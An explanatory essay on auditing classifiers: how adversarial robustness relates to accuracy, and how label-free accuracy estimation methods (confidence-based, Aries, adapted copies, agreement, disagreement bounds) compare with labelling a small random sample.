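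Stutz and colleagues object that the attack in this example changes the correct class. An attacked input looks just like a natural input whose strong feature is misleading, and nearly all such natural inputs belong to the other class. By their definition, the classifier that changes its answer is therefore correct, just as a digit reader should change its answer when a 5 turns into a 3. This is a good objection to using the theorem as evidence about real errors, but it doesn't account for the results on photographs, where people still recognise a dog after an attack adds faint speckles to the image.

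An accurate classifier can still make errors on images very close to the ones it gets right. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to separate pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The typical network was 95.8% accurate on test images, but a gradient attack could fool it on 90% of them. Random changes up to twice as large as the smallest successful attack fooled it on only 0.17% of these vulnerable images, even after 2,000 attempts on each, so random sampling can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error.

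### Results from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent comparison contradicts Su and colleagues. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 ImageNet classifiers and measured how much of its accuracy each one kept under two kinds of pixel attack. More accurate classifiers tended to keep a larger share. Hesse and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they used fewer and older models. Su and colleagues tested 18 classifiers, all from 2012 to 2017.

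Some training methods make classifiers both more accurate and harder to fool. When developers pretrained a network on unlabelled images before fine-tuning it on ImageNet, average accuracy rose from 81% to 84% and the surviving share from 16% to 24%. Such methods could make the two properties correlate across hundreds of classifiers even if neither causes the other.

Training a classifier on adversarial examples, known as adversarial training, usually makes it harder to fool but less accurate. Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the surviving share from 12% to 52% but lowered accuracy from 82% to 74%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained classifiers were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the type of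 attack they had trained against. Only two were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points.

Bunzel also lists an ordinary ImageNet classifier with 91% accuracy. The formula from Su and colleagues predicts zero distortion at about 88% accuracy and a negative distortion at 91%, which is impossible. Any trend among the classifiers of 2018 therefore can't have continued in that form.

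The trade-off isn't inevitable either. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that, for a simple problem (linear regression without noise), a method that adds unlabelled data to adversarial training removes the trade-off. In practice, the amount of data also matters. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on MNIST when they had few training images, but reduced it when they had many. On the drawn letters, Stutz and colleagues needed roughly one and a half to two times as much data for adversarial training to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

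For an auditor, the most useful comparisons are between classifiers with nearly the same accuracy. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) gives results for networks trained on 100 of ImageNet's classes, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for classifiers that developers had made robust. The last column below is accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy. The attacks differ between studies, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

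| Source | Classifiers compared | Accuracy | Share of accuracy that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse and colleagues | ResNet-50 / CLIP-L/14 | 76% / 76% | 3% / 32% |
| Hesse and colleagues | 19 designs: ordinary training / a longer, improved recipe | 79% / 80% | 12% / 47% |
| *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* | VGG-16 / DenseNet-161 | 82.5% / 83.3% | 50% / 69% |
| *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* | ResNet-50: ordinary / mild adversarial training | 79.0% / 79.3% | 58% / 93% |
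| *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* | Swin-B / ConvNeXt-S | 75.3% / 75.0% | 52% / 71% |

Mild adversarial training made the ResNet-50 far more resistant to attack and hardly changed its accuracy. This comparison is especially informative because the design and the task stayed the same. With much stronger adversarial training, accuracy fell to 69.9%.

Altering the training images gives equally mixed results. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares five ways of doing this on four datasets. Accuracy and robustness both rose in some cases, both fell in some, and in others only one of them improved.

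### Does the kind of distance explain the disagreement?

Most of these studies changed pixels, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured distance in latent space. This difference explains part of the disagreement, because a pixel attack can change an input in ways that real inputs never vary.

Suppose every scan has a completely black border. One classifier gives each scan a score u for how much the digit looks like a 5 rather than a 3, and answers "5" if u is above 0. A second classifier also measures the border's brightness, v, and answers "5" if u + 10v is above 0. On real scans v is always 0, so the two classifiers give identical answers and are equally accurate. For a scan with u = 1, the first classifier's boundary is at a distance of 1, but the second's is only 1/√(1² + 10²), or about 0.1, away. This is because an attacker can also change the second classifier's answer through the border,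 by darkening it below its usual level (if the scale allows it) to turn a "5" into a "3", or by brightening it to do the reverse. A search restricted to realistic scans leaves the border black, so it finds a distance of 1 for both classifiers.

Stutz and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Their pixel attacks changed images in directions almost perpendicular to the set of realistic images. As the test error of ordinarily trained networks fell, these attacks succeeded about as often as before, while attacks using realistic images succeeded much less often.

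Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring distances from inputs to the decision boundary. Ordinary pixel distances didn't generally predict how well a network would perform on new data, but they became good predictors when the search was restricted to the directions in which the data varies most. This method starts from training samples, which a black-box auditor doesn't have. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that earlier attempts to increase other kinds of distance during training had not improved performance on new data, so even a distance that predicts accuracy may not cause it.

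Latent distance is therefore the better choice for an auditor who wants to learn about accuracy. But the choice of distance can't fully explain why the studies disagree, since Hesse and colleagues and Su and colleagues both used pixel attacks, yet the former found a positive correlation with accuracy and the latter a negative one. In the border example, pixel distance can be large or small at the same accuracy, so its correlation with accuracy will depend on which classifiers a researcher compares. The most direct test of Zhao and colleagues' proposal would be to repeat their latent search on classifiers of many different designs, which these studies don't do.

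### Why distances cannot determine accuracy

Even perfect measurements of latent distance would not tell us how accurate a classifier is. Suppose we swap the outputs of a two-class classifier, so that it labels an image "tower" whenever it used to label it "church", and vice versa. The swap doesn't change which pairs of images get different labels, so the search makes the same queries, stops at the same image and returns the same Δz. But the accuracy changes from a to 1 − a. For the church and tower classifier of Zhao and colleagues, it would drop from 71.3% to 28.7%.

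An auditor could rule out the full swap by assuming that nobody would sell a classifier that does worse than guessing, but with ten classes, a smaller swap can leave accuracy far above guessing. Suppose a developer loads the names of the digits in the wrong order and exchanges only "4" and "9". Those two digits make up about a fifth of MNIST, so LeNet's accuracy would fall from 98.7% to about 79%, while its average Δz would remain exactly 1.61. An auditor would notice the mistake after reading a few scans, but that means supplying labels.

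Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, give a formula that shows what is missing:

error under attack ≤ ordinary error + share of inputs with a flip nearby

Without labels, an auditor can estimate the share of inputs for which some small change flips the classifier's prediction, but the auditor wants to know the ordinary error, which depends on labels. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 87% on ordinary images and 46% under attack. Its 54% error under attack therefore consisted of 13 percentage points of ordinary error and 41 points from nearby flips.

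Developers can make a classifier harder to fool without making it more accurate. Uesato and colleagues describe a method that uses an existing classifier to label a large collection of unlabelled images, then trains a new one to give the same answers even after small changes to the images. With enough images, the new classifier repeats the old one's answers on ordinary images, including the mistakes, but it takes larger changes to an image to alter those answers. An auditor who compared the size of the changes needed would prefer the new classifier, although the two would be equally accurate.

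A classifier can also be hard to fool because it is bad. The broken digit service that returns "5" for everything never flips, and it is right about one scan in ten. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes, say 0.1 wide. A perfect classifier has a boundary within 0.1 of every input, so an attacker who can move inputs that far always succeeds, and the classifier's error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Moving an input into the next stripe changes its correct class, so not all of the perfect classifier's flips are true errors, but an auditor who counts flips without labels can't tell which are.

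Distances also have no common scale. The random forest has an average Δz of 1.24 and 90.45% accuracy on digits, while TreeLSTM has an average Δz of 0.26 and 89.04% accuracy on entailment. The two tasks use different generators, with latent vectors of 64 and 100 numbers, so there is no reason to expect a given distance to mean the same thing in both. Even for one task, the distances depend on the generator.

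An auditor could try to calibrate Δz against accuracy using classifiers of known accuracy, but measuring that accuracy would take labels. A straight line through the random forest and LeNet rises by about 22 percentage points per unit of Δz. It reaches 100% at a Δz of 1.67, only slightly above LeNet's, so it would predict an accuracy above 100% for any classifier with a larger Δz. The entailment results don't lie on a straight line. Accuracy rises by 7.6 points as Δz goes from 0.12 to 0.14, then by 19.4 points as it goes from 0.14 to 0.26, so the second slope is less than half as steep as the first.

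### Distances that start from a mistake

A large Δz is a good sign only if the classifier was right about the seed. In the earlier example of the man who is "lost at the woods", the search moved the word-average classifier from a wrong answer to the right one, so Δz measures how large a change was needed to correct it. A larger Δz would have made the classifier seem more robust, but it would have meant that its error was harder to correct.

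Su and colleagues left out images that a classifier already got wrong, which required labels. Zhao and colleagues don't mention doing so. If they kept every sentence, about 38% of the distances for the word-average classifier were measured from a misclassified sentence, compared with 11% for TreeLSTM. Mistakes often lie close to the decision boundary, so including them would probably have lowered the average distances of the less accurate classifiers. This would strengthen the link between distance and accuracy in their data, but an auditor couldn't rely on the same effect for a classifier that makes its mistakes with confidence.

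### When a large change alters the class

In reply to the objection that large changes sometimes alter the class, Zhao and colleagues point out that other attacks have the same problem. They also argue that the size of the change is still useful for evaluating the classifiers concerned, because these "require much more substantial changes to the input".

Being hard to fool can be a sign of accuracy. If a classifier's output changes from "5" to "3" only once the image has really become a 3, its boundary between the two digits is in the right place. The large distance from the original image to that boundary counts in the classifier's favour, even though the search hasn't found an error.

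However, this argument holds only until the digit changes. Suppose people stop seeing a 5 and start seeing a 3 at a latent distance of 1.5. A service that flips at 0.8 is wrong because it changes its answer too early, and one that flips at 2.5 is wrong because it calls a clear 3 a "5" between 1.5 and 2.5. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of excessive insensitivity in classifiers trained to ignore small changes. Yet the service that flips at 2.5 would rank above one that flips at exactly 1.5 and makes no mistakes, if they were compared by average Δz. To know that 1.5 is the right distance, somebody has to look at the images and say which digit they show.

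## What would it take to estimate accuracy without labels?

Estimating accuracy without reading the images requires an assumption that rules out most of the possible ways to label them, and the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption. Suppose the digit service has answered all 10,000 scans in the folder. Without such an assumption, any assignment of digits to scans is possible, including the earlier example that exchanged the names of "4" and "9", so the service could be right about all of the scans, none of them, or any number in between.

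Most such methods also need a reference set of labelled examples like those the classifier was built on. They use it to estimate how accuracy changes under distribution shift, when the new data differ from the old.

### Why a reference set is not enough

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that even unlimited data of both kinds would not be enough by itself to determine accuracy. Even if we knew exactly how inputs and classes go together in the old data, and exactly how often each input occurs in the new data, we could work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if this knowledge and our assumptions about the shift left a single possible labelling of the new inputs. (Strictly, a labelling gives the probability of each class for each input, since some scans are ambiguous.) If two labellings remain,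 they differ on some inputs, and a classifier that follows the first labelling on those inputs is more accurate if the first is true than if the second is.

The result applies to any classifier. An auditor who argues that the company probably trained a sensible network in the usual way is adding an assumption.

To see the problem in numbers, suppose a classifier only has to tell 3s from 5s. Half of the reference set are 3s, and the classifier gets 95% of the 3s and 75% of the 5s right, so its accuracy is 85%. It answers "3" for 60% of these images, but for 88% of the images in the folder. At least two explanations fit:

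- The folder contains more 3s, but 3s and 5s look the same as before. This is label shift. The folder must then be 90% 3s, and the accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%.
- The folder contains more images of the kind that the classifier calls "3", but each kind of image is a real 3 as often as before. This is covariate shift. In the reference set, 79% of the "3" answers and 94% of the "5" answers were right. If we treat all images with the same answer as alike, the accuracy is 0.88 × 79% + 0.12 × 94% = 81%.

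The unlabelled images and the answers are identical in both cases, so no method can get both right. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes covariate shift as the common assumption among label-free methods. An auditor who uses such a method on a folder with label shift may get an estimate that looks precise but is wrong.

### Trusting the confidence scores

The simplest estimate is the average of the classifier's highest score for each input, called its average confidence. This works if the classifier is well calibrated on the new data, so that 90% of its answers with a score of 0.9 are right. Neural networks are usually overconfident, and two other methods use a reference set to correct for this.

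Difference of confidences (DoC) assumes that accuracy has fallen by as much as average confidence:

estimated accuracy = reference accuracy − (average confidence on the reference set − average confidence on the new inputs)

Garg and colleagues introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which sets a threshold t so that the share of reference examples scoring below t equals the error rate on the reference set. The share of new inputs scoring below t is the estimated error rate.

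Suppose the service is 97% accurate on the reference set, and its average confidence is 0.99 on that set and 0.95 on the folder. Average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 95% on the folder, and DoC gives 93%. If 3% of the reference images and 9% of the folder's images score below 0.70, ATC gives 91%.

In one test, Garg and colleagues trained a network on MNIST and tested it on three other collections of digits. As an estimate of accuracy, the network's average confidence was off by a mean of 21 percentage points, or 15 after calibration on the reference set. ATC was off by 2 to 5 points, depending on the version. But ATC did much worse on photographs of new kinds of object within familiar classes, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog, where its better version was off by 7 to 18 points on average.

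All three methods fail when a classifier gives high scores to wrong labels on a new kind of input. If barred 7s make up 4% of the folder and the service labels them "2" with a score of 0.99, average confidence will count nearly all of them as correct, and ATC will count all of them as correct. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) gives the same warning for radar, where conditions can change the relationship between scores and errors.

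### Learning accuracy by distance from the boundary

Zhao and colleagues treated a larger average distance from the decision boundary as a sign of higher accuracy. In *Aries*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) use labelled examples to measure the accuracy at each distance. They assume that a classifier is equally accurate on inputs equally far from the boundary.

Their program, Aries, estimates distance with dropout. It randomly switches off some of the network's neurons and classifies the same input, 50 times over. If all 50 answers agree, the input is probably far from the boundary, and if they are split, it is probably close. Aries then makes two estimates:

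1. It sorts the reference set into 50 buckets by how many of the answers agree, and measures the accuracy in each bucket. It sorts the new inputs into the same buckets, assumes that each bucket's accuracy is unchanged, and averages over the new inputs.
2. It divides the share of new inputs with unanimous answers by the same share in the reference set, and multiplies the result by the reference accuracy.

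Aries averages the two estimates. For a simplified example with two buckets, suppose that 80% of the reference set gets unanimous answers, and that the classifier is right on 98% of those inputs and 60% of the rest. Its accuracy on the reference set is then 90.4%. If only 60% of the new inputs get unanimous answers, the first estimate is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 60% = 82.8%. The second is 60/80 × 90.4% = 67.8%, so the final estimate is 75.3%.

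Hu and colleagues tested Aries on four networks and 13 kinds of altered photographs, such as brighter, blurred or foggy ones. The final estimates were off by only 0.03 to 2.60 points, even though the assumption failed. Brightening the photographs, for example, lowered one network's accuracy on those with unanimous answers from 99.57% to 95.10%. For ResNet101, each of the two estimates was off by about 7 points on average, but their average was off by only 0.27. The first estimate was too high and the second too low in 48 of the 52 tests, so the errors largely cancelled, but they may not do so for old forms.

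The number of buckets also matters. The average miss was 2.62 points with 10 buckets and 0.61 with 50. Hu and colleagues recommend 50 because it did best on these same tests, so we should expect somewhat larger misses on new tests.

### Comparing a classifier with an adapted copy

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation*, use adversarial examples to estimate accuracy with no reference set. They make a copy of the classifier, adapt it to the new inputs, and count how often the two disagree. The reasoning starts from an inequality:

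classifier's error rate ≤ share of inputs on which it disagrees with the copy + copy's error rate

If the copy were always right, the disagreement rate would equal the classifier's error rate. To make the copy more accurate, Lee and colleagues keep its last layer fixed and retrain the rest on the unlabelled inputs. The training rewards the copy for answering confidently, using all the classes about equally often, and giving similar answers to lightly and heavily altered versions of the same image.

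The copy still makes mistakes, especially near its decision boundary. Lee and colleagues therefore compare the classifier's answer for the original image with the copy's answer for an altered one:

estimated error rate = share of inputs x for which f(x) ≠ g(x + r)

Here g is the copy and r is the change to the pixels, up to a set size, that most alters the copy's scores. Such a small change doesn't change the copy's answer for an image far from the copy's boundary, but it can flip the answer for an image close to it, which usually adds an error to the count.

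This estimate missed the true accuracy by an average of 5.15 points over 63 combinations of old and new data. Lee and colleagues reduced the average error to 3.33 points by using a larger change for images on which the copy was uncertain or its scores differed from the classifier's, and by adjusting for the number of classes and the spread of colours. The best earlier method in their comparison also averaged 3.33 points, but it needs the old data. On six tasks with digits, their method missed by 2.15 points and DoC by 14.62.

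The size of the change matters a lot. With a fixed size, the method's estimate was off by 9.56 points when a classifier trained on webcam pictures of office objects was tested on pictures from Amazon, and the adjustments reduced this error to 5.23 points. Adapting the copy also matters. On the two groups of tasks where Lee and colleagues tried skipping that step, the average error rose by 3 points.

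The method can also get the right total by counting the wrong images. Suppose 4% of the scans lie near the copy's boundary and flip, although the service reads them correctly. Suppose also that the service and the copy both misread the barred 7s, which are another 4%. The method would count the first group as errors and miss the second, so its estimate of 4% would be right by luck. If the folder had no barred 7s, the method would report a similar error rate for a service that made no mistakes.

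### Agreement between classifiers

DeepXplore used disagreement between classifiers to find individual errors, and other researchers use it to estimate how many errors a classifier makes. In the simplest method, they train the same network twice on the same data from different random starting points. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), the share of new inputs on which the two networks agree roughly equals their accuracy if the inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

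Under distribution shift, both networks may agree on wrong answers. On the digit collections, this method's accuracy estimates were off by 24 points in Garg and colleagues' tests and by 28 points in Lee and colleagues' tests.

In 2022, Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate accuracy from the agreement between classifiers under some shifts in the data. If one plots many classifiers' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data, the points often lie close to a straight line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) explains that when this happens, the agreement between pairs of classifiers follows the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an auditor can use it to find the line.

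For example, suppose one pair of digit services agrees on 98% of the reference set and 90% of the folder, and another pair agrees on 94% and 82%. The line through these points is

new = 2 × old − 1.06

A service that is 97% accurate on the reference set should then be 88% accurate on the folder. An auditor would want many more than two pairs, to check whether the points lie on a line. According to the survey, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line under every kind of shift.

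### An upper limit on the error rate

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) argue in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that earlier estimates are good on average but tend to overestimate accuracy most when it has fallen furthest. They calculate an upper limit on the error rate instead.

They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on the reference set and to disagree with it as often as possible on the new inputs. The critic shows how badly the original could be doing if the true labels were the ones that the critic gives. Let D be the rate of disagreement on the new inputs minus the rate on the reference set. With n reference examples and m new inputs, the limit is

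error rate on the new data ≤ error rate on the reference set + D + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the classifier's error rate rises no more from the reference set to the folder than its rate of disagreement with the critic does. For 10,000 examples of each kind and a δ of 5%, the last term is about 2.7 points. If the service is wrong on 3% of the reference set, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the reference set and 14% of the folder, its error rate on the folder is at most 3 + (14 − 2) + 2.7 = 17.7%.

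The critic has to be simple, or it could disagree with everything in the folder and the limit would be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear functions of the network's internal features or raw scores. They report that the limit held in all their tests except a few that used one type of learned features.

The limit could be too low if training fails to find the most damaging critic. This can happen because training maximises a stand-in for disagreement rather than disagreement itself, a weakness that *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines. *ODD* (2025) revises the method to account for where the old and new data overlap.

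### Which methods hold up under distribution shift?

No method reliably estimates accuracy without labels. The broadest comparison, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested ten methods on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. Most of the methods ranked results well when the shift came from artificial damage such as noise or blur, but they generally failed on natural shifts, such as photographs from other cameras or places. Earlier research had mostly tested them on artificial damage, and Hu and colleagues also used artificial damage for Aries.

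*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) includes a useful baseline, which assumes that accuracy has not changed. Moreo trained three language models to classify reviews of films or businesses and tested them on mixtures that included reviews from another website. ATC had a larger error than the baseline in nine of the 18 combinations. It helped most where accuracy had changed most, and in one case the baseline was off by 11.3 points and ATC by 2.6. DoC had the best average rank in these tests.

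When the proportions of the classes changed instead, the best method was LEAP, which first estimates how common each class is. DoC was nearly as good. But the results varied greatly, and for one classifier LEAP's error was 32.5 points, compared with 27.3 for the baseline.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested several methods on 197 shifts, of which 190 were artificial and seven came from collections of skin photographs. ATC's estimates were off by 4.38 points on average and DoC's by 10.40. Calibrating the scores separately for each predicted class reduced these errors to 3.50 and 9.76. But when the new images came only from the two rarest classes in the training data, the methods' estimates were off by 27 points on average, or 21.7 with separate calibration. Li and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample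 when the shift may be severe.

Choosing the best of several classifiers can be easier than estimating the accuracy of one. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) ranked blood-cell models by how often they agreed with one another on unlabelled images. When classes were equally common, this ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the true ranking, compared with 0.27 for a ranking by accuracy on the old data. A ranking by the variety of each model's predictions did just as well, but failed when some classes became much more common than others. The agreement ranking was not tested under that condition.

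### Which methods work with black-box access?

| Method | What it assumes about the new data | Reference set needed? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Scores equal the chance of being right | No | Scores |
| DoC | Accuracy falls as much as confidence | Yes | Scores |
| ATC | The same threshold gives the right number of errors | Yes | Scores |
| Aries | Accuracy at each distance is unchanged | Yes | Dropout inside the network |
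| Adapted copy | The altered copy disagrees as often as the classifier errs | No | Parameters and gradients |
| Two trainings of one network | They disagree as often as they err | No | The design and training data |
| Agreement on a line | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line | Yes | Labels from several classifiers |
| Upper limit | The true labels are no worse than the critic's | Yes | Features or raw scores |

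If the digit service returns only labels, the auditor can use only agreement on a line, which requires several other digit classifiers. If the service also returns scores, the auditor can add the three confidence methods, unless the service rounds most scores to 1.00. The auditor may also be able to compute the upper limit by using the logarithms of the scores in place of raw scores.

The auditor also has to find a reference set. MNIST is public, but if the company trained the service on those images, its accuracy on them will be too high and every estimate based on it will be too optimistic.

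An auditor could build a black-box version of Aries by replacing dropout with a latent search and recording how often small latent changes flip each prediction. The auditor would still need labelled examples to learn what accuracy corresponds to each flip rate, and no published test shows that this relationship would hold on new data.

### What 200 labels buy

People can read digits quickly, so the auditor should compare all this with labelling some scans by hand. Suppose the auditor draws 200 scans at random from the folder, has someone read them, and finds the service got 180 right. The estimated accuracy is then 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. At Clarifai's price, the service's answers would cost 20 cents, and one person could probably read the scans in a quarter of an hour. That is far cheaper than a random latent search from even one scan.

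The interval assumes only that the sample is random and that the readers are right, and nothing about the classifier, its training data or the type of shift. A random sample from the folder does not measure how accurate the service will be on next year's forms.

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many labels. With 800 labels and the same accuracy, the interval would run from about 88% to 92%. Needing so many labels makes it hard to tell a service that is 97% accurate from one that is 98% accurate by sampling each separately.

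Comparing two services directly can take far fewer labels. Where they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 300 of the 10,000 scans, people need to read only those 300. Suppose the first service is right on 190 of them, the second on 80, and neither on 30. The first is then more accurate on the folder by exactly (190 − 80) / 10,000, or 1.1 percentage points.

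A label-free estimate can be more accurate than one from a small labelled sample when the label-free method's assumption holds. Hu and colleagues compared Aries with methods that label between 50 and 180 images, and Aries came closer to the true accuracy in 96 of 128 comparisons. They also found that elaborate ways of choosing which images to label did not consistently outperform choosing at random.

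### Adding a model's labels to people's

Prediction-powered inference makes a small number of human labels go further by adding a large number of labels from a model. The model might be another digit classifier or a vision-language model. The auditor has it label the whole folder, has people label a random sample, and uses the sample to correct the model:

estimated accuracy = accuracy on the folder according to the model + (accuracy on the sample according to people − accuracy on the sample according to the model)

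Suppose the service's accuracy, measured against the model's labels, is 94% on the folder and 93.5% on the sample of 200. Measured against human labels, its accuracy on the sample is 90%. The estimated accuracy on the folder is then 94 + (90 − 93.5) = 90.5%.

Combining the model's verdicts with the human labels makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the model and the people disagree about the service's answer on only nine of the 200 scans. In eight, the model accepts an answer that people reject, and in the other it rejects one that they accept. The margin of error is then about 2.9 points, compared with 4.2 for the human labels alone. The auditor would need about 400 human labels to get the same precision without the model.

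Without the human sample, the auditor would have reported 94%, which is probably too high. Models often make the same mistakes as the classifier they are used to check, especially if both learned from similar images. If both read barred 7s as "2", the model marks the service's answer as correct every time. A model that always gave the same answers as the service would put the service's accuracy at 100%. The correction would change this to 100 + (90 − 100) = 90%, exactly what people found in the sample, so the model would neither improve nor worsen the estimate.

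A labelling model that makes many mistakes can widen the margin of error. The auditor can give the model's labels less weight, down to zero, which leaves only the human estimate. Either way, people have to label a random sample of the same folder that the model labels. If they label only the clearest scans, the correction will be too small.

### Why the errors from a search are not an error rate

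An adversarial search does not draw a random sample of the inputs the service will receive. For Maryam and colleagues' GAN on MNIST, for example, people confirmed 44% of the flagged images as errors, but that figure doesn't show how often the classifier is wrong on ordinary digits. The search's success rate doesn't show this either, because it depends on how much effort goes into the search. The animal classifier that Zhu and colleagues tested, for instance, did far worse on images from optimised prompts than on images from plain ones.

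Choosing real inputs because they look suspicious causes the same problem. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks unlabelled inputs so that people who read them in order find errors early. It ranks highest the inputs whose features fall between two classes, or far from the training examples of the predicted class. This is a good way to find errors to fix, but the error rate among the first few hundred inputs will be far higher than in the whole collection.

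With real scans, an auditor can correct for this by also sampling the scans that weren't selected. Suppose people read the 100 scans with the smallest margins between the top two scores and find 40 errors. They then read 100 scans drawn at random from the other 9,900 and find two. Each scan in the random sample represents 99 scans, so the estimated number of errors in the folder is 40 + 2 × 99 = 238, or about 2.4%. Pooling the two groups without this weighting would give 42 errors in 200, or 21%. The weighted estimate still has a wide margin of error because it depends heavily on the two errors found in the random sample.

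No such correction is available for the images from a latent search. To weight a generated 5 with a dim vertical stroke correctly, the auditor would have to know how often people write a 5 like that, which the search doesn't measure.
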